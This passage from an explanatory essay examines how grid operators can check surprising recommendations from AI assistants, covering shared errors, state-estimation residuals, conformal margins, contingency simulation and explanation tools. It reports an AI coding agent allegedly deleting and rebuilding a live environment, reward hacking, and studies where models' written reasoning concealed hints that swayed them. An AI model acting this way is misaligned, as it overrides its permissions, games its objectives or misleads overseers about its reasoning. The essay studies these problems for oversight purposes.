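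| Assistant 80%, operator 85%, independent errors | 2,900 | 41% | 85% |

In the third row, the assistant makes 100 mistakes, as many as in the first, but now nobody objects to 90 of them. Disagreements are also rarer, and the assistant is right in nearly all of them. An owner who judged it by how its disagreements with operators turned out would therefore relax the review when it was missing most of the mistakes.

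Go programs provide a real case of shared errors. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary only against KataGo, a superhuman program. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned its strategy and used it without computer help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way. The adversary's exact moves don't carry over well between programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which is also superhuman.

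A second AI system is a weaker check than its accuracy suggests when it shares the first system's errors. If it is right 99 per cent of the time but shares nine-tenths of those errors, it objects to only 10 of every 100 mistakes the first system makes. A human operator who is right 95 per cent of the time and errs independently objects to 95. Amateur Go players have almost no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game, but they can easily learn to see when a ring of its stones is about to be captured, a threat KataGo can miss.

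Some designs make operators and AI systems more likely to share errors. *The Evolution of Grid Operations* describes how a team from the company La Javaness won recognition at the Paris Region AI Challenge for Energy Transition in June 2023 and has since been developing its prototype into an assistant for grid dispatchers. The sensible aim is to keep experienced operators' expertise available after they retire. Such an assistant would probably surprise its users less often than one trained by trial and error in a simulator. But it would also tend to inherit whatever the retiring operators had always got wrong, and successors who had learned the same mistakes would see the assistant agree with them.

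### Why unfamiliar switching is to be expected

Some real grid decisions don't fit the assumption of two actions with one right answer. Suppose a substation has two busbars and eight lines, each of which can connect to either bar. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the lines, or 128 if swapping the two bars makes no difference. Ten such substations have 128¹⁰ combined arrangements, or about 10²¹. Operators have used a tiny fraction of them. Most of the rest are useless or dangerous, but a program that searches beyond the usual arrangements will often propose one that nobody on the shift has seen, so unfamiliarity alone is weak evidence of a fault.

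Several of these arrangements may relieve the same overload. Mussi and colleagues list three goals for an assistant that helps manage congested grids: relieving overloads, using more renewable power by reducing emergency changes to the output of thermal power stations, and lightening the operators' workload. A switching action may serve the first two goals but add to the workload. If the assistant proposes the split and the operator would have shifted generation, both options may relieve the overload, and the better choice may depend on how much one values cheap power and a lighter workload. Many control room disagreements are probably like this, so counting them all as errors would exaggerate how often surprising decisions are wrong.

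Operators may also become less accurate if they don't get help. E&E News reported a warning from researchers at the French grid operator RTE, the American Electric Power Research Institute and other partners that grids full of renewable power and electric vehicles will become too complex and fast-moving for people to manage unaided. With the assistant at 99 per cent and the operator down to 90, the assistant would be right in about 92 per cent of disagreements. But AI may also struggle with the added complexity. Mussi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has difficulty with large networks.

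These considerations don't give a percentage for real grids. To get one, a grid owner would have to log the operators' own choices before they saw the assistant's, and then find out which choice was better. A simulator can make that comparison for most switching actions. The logging has to be routine and start before anyone needs the percentage.

### The deleted environment at Amazon

In a disputed case from computing services, by contrast, a surprising action went badly. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, had been down for 13 hours in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro make certain changes. Kiro decided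 it was best to delete the system's environment and rebuild it.

Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected one service for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving a different AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false".

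The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can choose a drastic action and a badly set permission can allow it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The newspaper reported that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This supports its view that access was a cause, but also suggests that it saw value in having another person review such actions first.

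Neither account shows whether Kiro's decision contained a reasoning flaw. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common way to repair a test system, where the interruption doesn't matter. If Kiro mistook a live system for a test system, its inputs or its inference were at fault. If it knew the system was live and gave little weight to the interruption, the fault was in its objective. Telling these apart would require a record of the information Kiro had, which the public statements don't include.

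The Amazon case doesn't show how often AI tools make mistakes either. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't say how many changes the tools made or how many went wrong. The interruption to a single billing tool was also much less serious than a blackout. The case matters to the arithmetic mainly because the 95 per cent catch rate assumes somebody has a chance to disagree. When an agent acts with an engineer's permissions and no second person reviews its actions, nobody can object to its errors until customers notice them.

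### When more operators use AI

Percentages for one assistant and one operator don't account for everyone else on the network. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulates what might happen as AI spreads among the companies on a grid.

They adapted an existing game-theory model with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much demand to take on for their customers. Each player wants to lower its costs or raise its benefits, and all of them lose heavily when supply and demand don't match. At each step the model picks one player to reconsider. The player chooses action *a* with probability

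Pr(*a*) = exp[*T* · *u*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*T* · *u*(*a*′)]

where *u*(*a*) is the payoff of the action given what the others last did, and the sum runs over every action the player can consider. A high *T* makes the best action very likely, but poor ones always keep some chance. If *T* is 1 and the worse of two actions scores 7 points lower, a player picks it about 0.09 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 such choices, the chance of its happening at least once is about 60 per cent.

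In the main experiment, players with AI could consider every possible action, while players without it could consider only actions close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each kind and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number. With one or three adopters of each kind, the players' total welfare rose towards its best level and stayed there. With more adopters, welfare rose faster, but a growing number of runs then dropped to a much worse level, about 300 times as far below zero as where the good runs ended. In the researchers' version of the original model, no run that settled at the worse level recovered.

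In the working paper's model, the slip starts when a player with a wide choice of actions happens to pick a poor one, which can cause a large swing. The next player may be of the wrong kind to offset it, may not be allowed to make a big enough change, or may make a mistake of its own. Players without AI make poor choices too, but theirs are small, and Tapia and colleagues suggest that these players act as a buffer. RAND's summary for general readers says the slip happened because operators without AI "struggled to make sense of" the others' unexpected moves. The working paper doesn't support that explanation, because the players in its model don't try to understand each other.

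Explanations would not help the players in this model, since they already have the information they need and lack only the room to respond. When the researchers confined the AI players to actions near their current ones, the runs no longer collapsed and settled at a level well above the bad one but clearly below the best. The runs also didn't collapse when the researchers gave the AI players only faster decisions, only more reliable communications or only a stronger preference for the best action.

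The paper is exploratory and has not been through formal peer review. The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. The model has no overloaded lines or spreading failures, so the "worse level" is a loss of welfare, not a blackout. They also warn that a different algorithm might behave differently. Still, the simulations illustrate one way an AI system that usually chooses well can make a network less stable as more operators adopt it.

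### Right in one control room and wrong in the next

The misreading in RAND's summary points to a risk the model leaves out. An action can be sound given all the information in its own control room and still do harm because the neighbours did not expect it.

Suppose the busbar split would push 80 megawatts onto a line that belongs to the neighbouring grid company. The line carries 400 megawatts and can take 500. The assistant's simulation shows 480 after the split, which is safe. That same evening, the neighbour is planning a routine change that will add 60 megawatts to the line. Its simulation shows 460, which is also safe. If both changes go ahead, the line will carry 540 megawatts and overload.

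Both decisions were justified by the information each control room had. If the first operator had shifted generation as usual, the neighbour might have anticipated it and left room, because the two companies have watched each other handle hot evenings for years. The neighbour had no such basis for anticipating the split. An assistant trained on one company's network may never learn that familiar actions are valuable because neighbours can anticipate them, and a test of its accuracy that covers only that network will count the split as correct.

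This is a reason to tell people about an unusual action, which is less disruptive than refusing it. The neighbour needs to know that 80 megawatts are coming and when, but not why the assistant preferred the split. A phone call before the breaker moves would let one of the two companies wait.

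## How can operators tell a correct surprise from a reasoning flaw?

Warning the neighbouring control room removes one danger of the busbar split, but the operator still has to decide whether the split is sound. Five kinds of fault can lead to a bad recommendation.

| Where the fault lies | How it could lead to the split |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A broken meter reports far more power than the line carries |
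| Training range | A wind farm that opened after training sends power the opposite way from usual |
| Model of the plant | The assistant learned in a simulator that connects one line to the wrong busbar |
| Objective | The reward counts overloaded lines but not customers who lose their supply |
| Inference | Everything above is sound, but the program confuses two units or ranks a worse option first |

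These kinds of flaw overlap. For example, a wind farm missing from the training data is probably missing from the training simulator too. But the flaws need different repairs, and a test that exposes a broken meter may miss a badly chosen reward.

Suppose the overloaded line is rated at 600 megawatts and its meter reads 660. At 19:02, the assistant recommends the split. As before, the operator must start the split by 19:18 or start shifting generation by 19:08.

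### Cross-checking the readings

Power that flows into a busbar must flow out, so operators can check the meters around a substation against one another. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes American operators doing this in their heads as they scan their screens. When a line shows zero flow, for example, they ask whether its breaker is really open.

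A state estimator does the same for the whole grid. It takes every measurement, including contradictory ones, and calculates the voltages and flows that fit them best. The gap between a reading and its fitted value is called a residual. Software divides each residual by the spread that ordinary meter error would produce, and engineers commonly investigate results above about 3.

Suppose the meter on the apparently overloaded line reads 660 megawatts, but the other readings imply that the line carries only 563. If the ordinary error for this residual is 6 megawatts, the residual is about 16 times the ordinary error ((660 − 563) / 6), so the meter is almost certainly broken. The line is within its rating and needs no remedy. If the other readings had implied 655 megawatts, the residual would have been smaller than the ordinary error and the overload would be real.

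The calculation takes almost no time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Achievements* lists a state estimator that runs in half a second. Sending someone to inspect the meter could take longer than the operator has, so she usually has to decide from the other readings.

Residuals expose readings that disagree with one another, so readings that are all wrong in a consistent way can pass. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, tested residuals and several other checks on a simulated rural grid. Three AI agents ran the grid: one forecast supply and demand, one estimated voltages, and one, a very small language model, chose how to use batteries and when to cut renewable output. The researchers injected errors into the agents' messages and measured which checks detected them. Their own detector, which feeds residuals into a neural network, did badly on messages replayed from an earlier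 time, because old figures still agree with one another. A control room can catch some replayed messages by checking when each reading arrived.

Correct readings don't guarantee a correct decision either. In the worst incident of the unprotected runs, no measurement was faulty, but the third agent made a unit or scale error in its own instruction, and the voltage rose above its limit at seven points on the grid.

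### Unfamiliar conditions

Once the operator knows the readings are right, she can check whether they resemble anything in the assistant's training data. The simplest test compares each reading with its range in that data. Bahi and Masrur's detector, for instance, compares a claimed renewable output with the highest output in the training data for the same month and time of day.

A combination of readings can be unusual even when each reading is normal. Loads across a grid tend to rise and fall in a few shared patterns, so the detector also measures how much of the current situation those patterns don't explain. At the substation, each line's flow might be normal for a hot evening, even though strong wind, heavy demand and a missing line have never occurred together before. Software can flag such a combination within a fraction of a second.

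Line faults on hot evenings are rare, so the alarm will tend to sound when the operator most needs help. The alarm is a reason to check the split separately, but it doesn't mean the split is wrong.

Better alarms are hard to build. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried to detect unfamiliar conditions by comparing how likely each change in a system's state was when run forwards and backwards, but the comparison added no benefit in its experiments. The paper also notes that a missed alarm can let dangerous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the warning.

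### A margin of error from past cases

The assistant predicts that the split will bring the line down to 540 megawatts. Conformal prediction is a method that turns such a figure into a range, using the errors of earlier predictions. Suppose engineers have 19 past switching actions that the assistant did not train on. For each, they take the difference between the predicted and the measured flow, ignoring its sign. In order of size, the 19 errors in megawatts are:

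2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 21, 25, 38

For *n* past cases and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the *k*-th smallest error, where *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives *k* as

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and a miss rate of 10 per cent, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th error is 25 megawatts, so the range runs from 515 to 565, safely below the line's rating.

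The method needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Over many cases, the true flow will fall inside the range at least 90 per cent of the time, provided each new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that nothing sets it apart. This holds only on average, and an operator facing a split that nobody on the shift has seen has good reason to think her case is not average.

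Engineers could calibrate on busbar splits alone, but the formula requires at least nine splits for a 90 per cent range and 19 for a 95 per cent range. A control room that rarely splits busbars would have to take cases from other substations or from simulations. Pooling all kinds of action gives a larger sample but can hide large differences between them. When Bahi and Masrur pooled six kinds of message, 5 per cent of the sound figures raised an alarm overall, as intended, but the rate for individual kinds ranged from 0.6 to 26 per cent. Calibrating each kind separately narrowed the spread to 4.8 to 7.7 per cent.

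Calibration also fails when conditions change. *Green SARC* (2026), which forecasts the running costs of AI systems, used short conversations to set a range meant to cover 90 per cent of cases, then applied it to long ones. The range then covered 98.8 per cent of cases, which was safe but made the software reject work needlessly. Adjusting the range as new errors arrived brought coverage back to 90 per cent.

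Bahi and Masrur found a dangerous failure in a voltage margin meant to cover 95 per cent of errors when their software corrected a faulty action. The margin, calculated from undisturbed estimates, covered only 33.2 per cent because the estimates were worse during those corrections. A new margin, calculated from corrected actions, was almost four times as wide. It covered 95.6 per cent of cases on the test days, but only 84 per cent while errors were being injected into the output of the forecaster or the estimator.

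Adjusting as errors arrive suits an AI service with thousands of requests, but a control room may wait years between emergencies of the same kind. Another option is to widen the range in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a way to do this, given a limit on how far conditions may have shifted. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such comparisons between old and new conditions are difficult in practice, particularly with many variables.

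### Simulating the split

A power-flow model calculates where power would go after the split. In the N-1 test, or contingency analysis, engineers then remove each line, transformer and generator from the model in turn and repeat the calculation to see whether the grid would survive losing any one of them. This can expose an error caused by faulty inference or an unfamiliar situation, because the physics doesn't depend on what the assistant has seen before.

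Suppose the model also gives a load of 540 megawatts on the line, rising to 585 after the worst single loss. The split passes, but if the 25-megawatt margin also applies after a further loss, the line could reach 610, which is over its rating.

*Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) describes the same kind of discrepancy in air traffic. A flight plan passed a check based on exact arrival times, but when the check allowed for 139 seconds of timing uncertainty, it showed that the aircraft could arrive while a weather hazard was active. The uncertainty estimate was imperfect, with a capture rate of 69.6 per cent on 23 real flights.

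The N-1 test is fast when a current model of the grid is already running. North American rules require grid operators to assess reliability every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that operators do so about every five minutes. The California grid operator's software can simulate up to 10,000 losses every two minutes, according to T&D World's *California ISO Adds Real-Time Contingency Analysis Software*. At that speed, testing the split against several hundred losses would take seconds.

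Many promising switching actions fail a thorough test. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes software that planners at two European grid companies are evaluating. It screens hundreds of thousands of switching combinations with a fast linear approximation of power flow, then checks the best with a full calculation. On one grid, only 16.9 per cent of the candidates passed. About a quarter failed because the overloads hadn't improved or because more lines were overloaded. For many others, the full calculation found no solution, which may mean that voltage would collapse or only that the data were poor.

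These figures come from one stressed moment on one historic day, and the candidates came from a search rather than a trained assistant. Still, an assistant that learned from the approximation could recommend actions with the same weaknesses. The full calculation is a better check than a second neural network that imitates it. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) trained such networks on grids with 30, 57 and 118 nodes and tested them on one with 500. Training on several grids did not close the accuracy gap.

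Testing a plan one step at a time can lead an operator to reject a good plan. On the other grid in Westerbeck and colleagues' study, the best plans cut the overload from 1,269 to 160 megawatts, but no plan with a single split or a single disconnection passed. Each action made matters worse unless it was combined with another. A good plan would therefore look harmful to an operator who simulated only its first step, and stopping after that step would leave the grid in a worse state. Operators need to simulate the finished plan and every state on the way to it.

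The software leaves out short-circuit currents and dynamic stability, which is the grid's ability to settle after a disturbance. Westerbeck and colleagues rely on operators to study those if necessary. A static power-flow model calculates only the state in which the grid settles, so it can't show an oscillation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission grid operators, lists oscillations and gaps in voltage control among the causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. In the half-hour before the blackout, operators' efforts to counter the oscillations inadvertently raised the voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*.

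Other networks can use the same approach where they have a good simulator. Mussi and colleagues describe Flatland, which simulates railway traffic, and BlueSky, which simulates air traffic. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents an agent that simulates every candidate instruction before issuing it, accounting for uncertainty in aircraft speeds. The evidence for this agent so far comes from controllers' reviews and initial trials in a simulated airspace.

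### Doing nothing and the usual remedy

The split could put 610 megawatts on a 600-megawatt line. Whether that is reason enough to refuse it depends on the operator's other options, so she simulates those as well.

| Option | Load on the line | After the worst further loss | With margin of error | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 660 MW | Protection disconnects the line at 19:20 anyway | – | – |
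| Shift generation | 570 MW | 595 MW | 607 MW | 19:08 |
| Split the busbars | 540 MW | 585 MW | 610 MW | 19:18 |

Shifting generation has a smaller margin of error, 12 megawatts, because engineers have many past cases to learn from, but it could still exceed the rating by almost as much as the split could. Doing nothing is worse than either. Comparing the options takes little longer than running a single simulation, and it stops the operator from holding the unfamiliar action to a standard that the familiar one would also fail.

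The column for further losses deserves more weight than the one for present load. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) compared two automatic agents on a simulated grid. One chose the action that left the lowest load on the busiest line, while the other chose the action that would keep that load low if any line failed. The second agent performed better with and without outages.

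A comparison can also show that a surprising action is correct but adds too little benefit to justify its complexity. On one of Westerbeck and colleagues' grids, the best plan cut the overload to 905 megawatts by splitting two substations and disconnecting two lines. Disconnecting the two lines alone cut it to 918 megawatts. The 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and the researchers expect operators to prefer the simpler plan.

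### Changing the inputs and polling other models

Every reading contains some error, so a good recommendation shouldn't change when the readings shift slightly. Software can test this by rerunning the assistant a few hundred times, varying the meter readings and the wind forecast within their normal errors. If the assistant recommends the split in nearly every run, the recommendation is stable. A learned policy usually answers in milliseconds, so the test takes seconds.

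An answer that keeps changing suggests a faulty inference or options that are nearly equal. Operators can infer less from a consistent answer, because an assistant with the wrong model of the grid can give the same bad answer every time.

Operators can poll separately trained models to look for errors that only one of them makes. Bahi and Masrur trained five forecasters and five estimators, and sampled five answers from their language model. The poll was the best of their checks at finding errors they had injected into forecasts, since the other models still gave the original answer. It did far worse on errors the forecaster made itself, flagging only 19.4 per cent of its wrong load forecasts. All five forecasters had been trained on the same data and made the same mistakes.

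A useful second opinion therefore needs to come from a different source. At the substation, the owner could compare the trained assistant with a program that searches for switching actions using the full power-flow equations. If both choose the split, their agreement is stronger evidence for it than five votes from copies of the assistant, although both may still rely on the same record of which line connects where.

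### Where the predicted gain comes from

An assistant can earn a high score in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward is wrong from cases where the program exploits a gap or bug in its training environment, and notes that the two overlap. At the substation, a reward that penalized only overloaded lines would rise if the split cut off a district, because the lines would then carry less power. If the simulator omitted the failure of a whole busbar, the assistant could exploit that gap to improve its score by crowding important lines onto one bar.

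To test for this, the operator or her software breaks the predicted gain into load on each line, customers supplied, voltage, cost, and number of switching actions. The simulations have already produced most of these figures, so the comparison takes seconds. If the line cools because power takes another path and every customer stays connected, the gain is the one she wanted. If demand falls by 70 megawatts, the gain comes from supplying less power, which is the flaw she was checking for.

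The quantities have to come from outside the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log measures of the real task separately during training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why, with experiments in which training agents directly on the visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve their hidden safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

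In Westerbeck and colleagues' software, an ordinary score can favour a doubtful plan. On one grid, the penalty is the total overload in megawatts, plus 200 for each line already overloaded and 50 for each line that some single loss would overload. A plan that removed 300 megawatts of overload but exposed two more lines to overload after a single loss would still score 200 points better. The full check counts such lines separately and rejects a plan that increases their number. One of the two grid companies also penalises plans that make busbar failures worse, while the other currently leaves such failures out.

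Software can detect reward hacking automatically, but the methods are less settled. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) searched 15,247 training episodes, mostly from video games and simulated robots, for six kinds of reward hacking. Their countermeasures made it up to 54.6 per cent less frequent in controlled conditions, but they found that false alarms and changing conditions were harder to manage in practice.

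### Detection rates in a simulated grid

Bahi and Masrur's experiment allows a direct comparison of several checks. The first column of figures gives the share of faulty messages that each check caught when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of sound messages. The other columns give a score from 0 to 1, which is higher for checks that find faults without raising false alarms.

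| Check | Faults caught | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plausibility rules | 71.7% | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.739 |
| State-estimation residuals | 57.6% | 0.357 | 0.874 | 0.605 |
| Learned model of normal messages | 77.4% | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Power-flow simulation | 56.1% | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |
| Poll of several models | 67.8% | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
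| Same poll, ignoring small deviations | 86.2% | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| GridAnchor | 81.4% | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |

Simulation scores almost zero on forecasts because it uses them as inputs without checking them. GridAnchor did best on voltages and actions, which physics constrains tightly, and the polls did best on forecasts. GridAnchor's overall lead over the learned model of normal messages was too small to be statistically clear. Bahi and Masrur recommend combining physical checks for estimates and actions with polls for forecasts.

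Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, most alarms can be false if faults are rare. In the experiment, 3.7 per cent of the scored messages were faulty. At that rate, GridAnchor would catch about 301 of the 370 faults in 10,000 messages and raise about 96 false alarms, so about three in four alarms would be real. If only one message in 1,000 were faulty, it would catch about 8 of the 10 faults and raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 13 would be real. After answering a dozen false alarms, an operator might well dismiss the next alarm.

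Simpler checks, such as state-estimation residuals and power-flow simulation, missed some faulty messages but caught the faults that would have done harm. Over 16 simulated days, the unprotected agents carried out about 38 faulty actions per run. They carried out none with GridAnchor, and also none with the simpler checks when Bahi and Masrur combined them with the same procedure for correcting actions.

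The tests used artificial errors, a simulated grid, and a language model that was tiny by current standards. A large commercial model might fail in other ways. The percentages are therefore more useful for ranking the checks than for predicting how well any of them would perform in a control room.

### Shared assumptions and lucky results

Suppose a maintenance crew moved a line to the other busbar last month and nobody updated the grid records. The assistant and the simulator both use those records, so both predict 540 megawatts after the split when the true figure would be 630. The split still passes the N-1 test, beats the alternatives and stays stable when software varies the readings.

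The operator can look for such an error by simulating a moment for which she already has measurements. If the simulator can't reproduce the flows metered at 18:55, before the fault, she shouldn't trust its forecast for 19:10. The check takes seconds, but it tests only the parts of the model that mattered at 18:55, so it would miss a wrong record for a breaker that had no effect on the flow before the fault. Comparing measured and predicted flows straight after switching would also reveal the error.

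If the outcome then matches the simulator's prediction, the simulator was right about this action, but the match is only weak evidence about the assistant's reasoning. In Bahi and Masrur's unprotected runs, about 90 per cent of the injected faults led to no faulty action. Suppose the operator puts the chance that the assistant has a particular flaw at 10 per cent, and that decisions turn out well 90 per cent of the time with the flaw and 99 per cent without it. One good result lowers her estimate only to about 9.2 per cent.

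### Justified without an explanation

Running more tests also makes a false alarm on a sound decision more likely. If six independent tests each raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, at least one will do so in about 26 per cent of sound cases. The operator therefore can't require a decision to pass every test, but she shouldn't just count passes and failures either, because some failures matter more than others. An unfamiliar-input alarm is a reason to examine the simulation more closely, while a broken meter removes the reason for acting, however well the split performs in the other tests.

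With a current grid model and the software ready, she could have all the results by 19:06, two minutes before she would lose the option of shifting generation. If the results are good, she knows that the overload is real, that the split would relieve it without cutting off anyone's power, and that the grid would be about as secure as after the usual remedy. She would have the same grounds if a colleague had suggested the split, and she hasn't needed the assistant's account of its reasoning.

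That justifies opening the breaker tonight. It makes a bad reading or a serious reasoning error unlikely, but the assistant could still share an error with the simulator, or have a hidden objective that happens to favour the right action this time. On another evening, the same objective might favour a split that fails the N-1 test. The operator would then reject the split and, if she had finished the tests by 19:08, could still shift generation.

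## Do explanations expose a system's errors?

An explanation could reveal a hidden objective, or an error that the assistant shares with the simulator, but only if it accurately describes how the assistant decided and the operator notices what is wrong. Even a short, clear explanation can be untrue, and an accurate one can run to more pages than anyone could check in six minutes.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

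Many explanation tools use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the result. SHAP, one of the best known, uses the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing the gains of a joint venture. Each partner gets the average of what they would add across every order in which the partners could join.

Suppose the assistant scores each remedy from 0 to 100, and two of its inputs differ this evening from their ordinary values. The meter on the overloaded line reads 660 megawatts instead of 500, and the forecast shows the wind falling. The software reruns the assistant with each input set to either its ordinary value or this evening's.

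| Meter reading | Wind forecast | Score for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 20 |
| This evening's | Ordinary | 50 |
| Ordinary | This evening's | 30 |
| This evening's | This evening's | 90 |

Changing the meter reading first adds 30 points, and changing it after the forecast adds 60, so the meter gets the average, 45. The forecast adds 10 or 40 and gets 25. Together they account for the whole rise from 20 to 90. With *n* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

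φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs over every set of the other inputs and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* have this evening's values. With thirty inputs there are more than 500 million such sets for each input, so in practice the software estimates the credit from a sample.

The operator can use the result to decide which meter to check first, but not to determine whether that meter is broken, because a false reading of 660 receives the same credit as a true one.

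The credit each input receives also depends on the reference case. Suppose the software's reference is a hot evening last week, when the line carried 640 megawatts and the wind was steady. The assistant scores the split at 45 for that evening, and at 80 if only the forecast changes to this evening's. The meter's credit falls to 7.5 and the forecast's rises to 37.5. Both calculations are correct, but an operator who sees only the second would have little reason to suspect the meter.

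Some of the reruns also use meter readings that no real grid could produce. If the software sets one meter to 500 megawatts while neighbouring meters still imply 660, the assistant receives a combination of readings that wasn't in its training data. Its score may then be arbitrary, but it still counts towards the average. A dishonest supplier could even build a model that detects such artificial inputs and produces innocuous outputs for them.

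An owner can check an attribution tool by scrambling the numbers the model learned in training and generating the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it wasn't describing what the model had learned.

### Models that people can read

An attribution tool that matched the assistant in every situation would have to be about as complicated as the assistant. A simpler tool leaves something out, and the operator can't know whether the missing part matters to the current decision. This limitation supports Cynthia Rudin's position that high-stakes work should not rely on black-box models. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise owners to explore interpretable models where possible.

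The patrol robot that Luckcuck and colleagues designed for a nuclear waste store shows how a readable system would explain its decisions. When its sensors show an obstacle on the way to waypoint B, the robot goes to waypoint C instead. It records which observation triggered which plan, so it can report the obstacle if the operator asks about the change. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the supposed obstacle. The operator could then see if the robot had mistaken a shadow for a steel drum.

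That error is possible because a learned model still recognises the objects. The robot's explanation would faithfully report a false belief. Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Existing software can check every possible run of such a program and prove, for example, that the robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but the robot might still be somewhere else.

The usual objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. That loss is worth accepting only if reading the rules improves the operator's judgement. Suppose a readable assistant is right 97 per cent of the time, a black box 99 per cent and the operator 95 per cent, with independent errors. Over 10,000 decisions, the operator and the readable assistant disagree 770 times. If reading the rules helps her settle 90 per cent of those disagreements correctly, 77 wrong actions go ahead, plus 15 where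 both are wrong, for a total of 92. With the black box, about 153 wrong actions go ahead if she settles 75 per cent of disagreements correctly, but only 64 if she can settle 90 per cent without reading any rules. Rules that run to thousands of lines probably won't improve her judgement.

Some language-model systems aim for the same benefit by translating a question into a short computer program and running it, so that the program is the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this approach and notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can put into symbols. Even for a question about line ratings, an engineer would have to check that the program matches the intended question.

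### Testing written reasoning with hints

Most language-model agents write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may leave out some of what influenced the agent's decision, even though it looks like a record of how the agent decided.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently affected it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

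According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study tested two models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a detailed account isn't a sign of an honest one. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time, so reading their reasoning would rarely have revealed the reward hacking.

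Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer were acknowledged least often, at 35.5 per cent. An agent in a control room might similarly repeat last week's recommendation to stay consistent, then cite only the current readings as its reasons.

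These rates are less exact than they look. When Young applied three ways of judging acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The wide range matters a great deal to an operator who finds nothing suspicious in the text. Suppose she puts the chance that an improper influence produced the recommendation at 10 per cent, and that the text never mentions such an influence when there wasn't one. If the model discloses 25 per cent of these influences, a text that mentions none lowers her estimate only to 7.7 per cent. If it discloses 89.9 per cent, her estimate falls to 1.1 per cent. She would need to know the disclosure rate for her own agent, on her own kind of task, before being much reassured by such a text.

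She may also be reading the wrong text, because many systems keep the reasoning separate from the answer they display. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. One model mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 displayed answers.

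A word search is a crude measure because the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, and so is more likely to include a word such as "source" or "pattern" by accident. Even so, an owner who buys an agent that shows only its final answer probably loses a good deal of evidence.

### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

A hint test looks for one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three, each with its own test:

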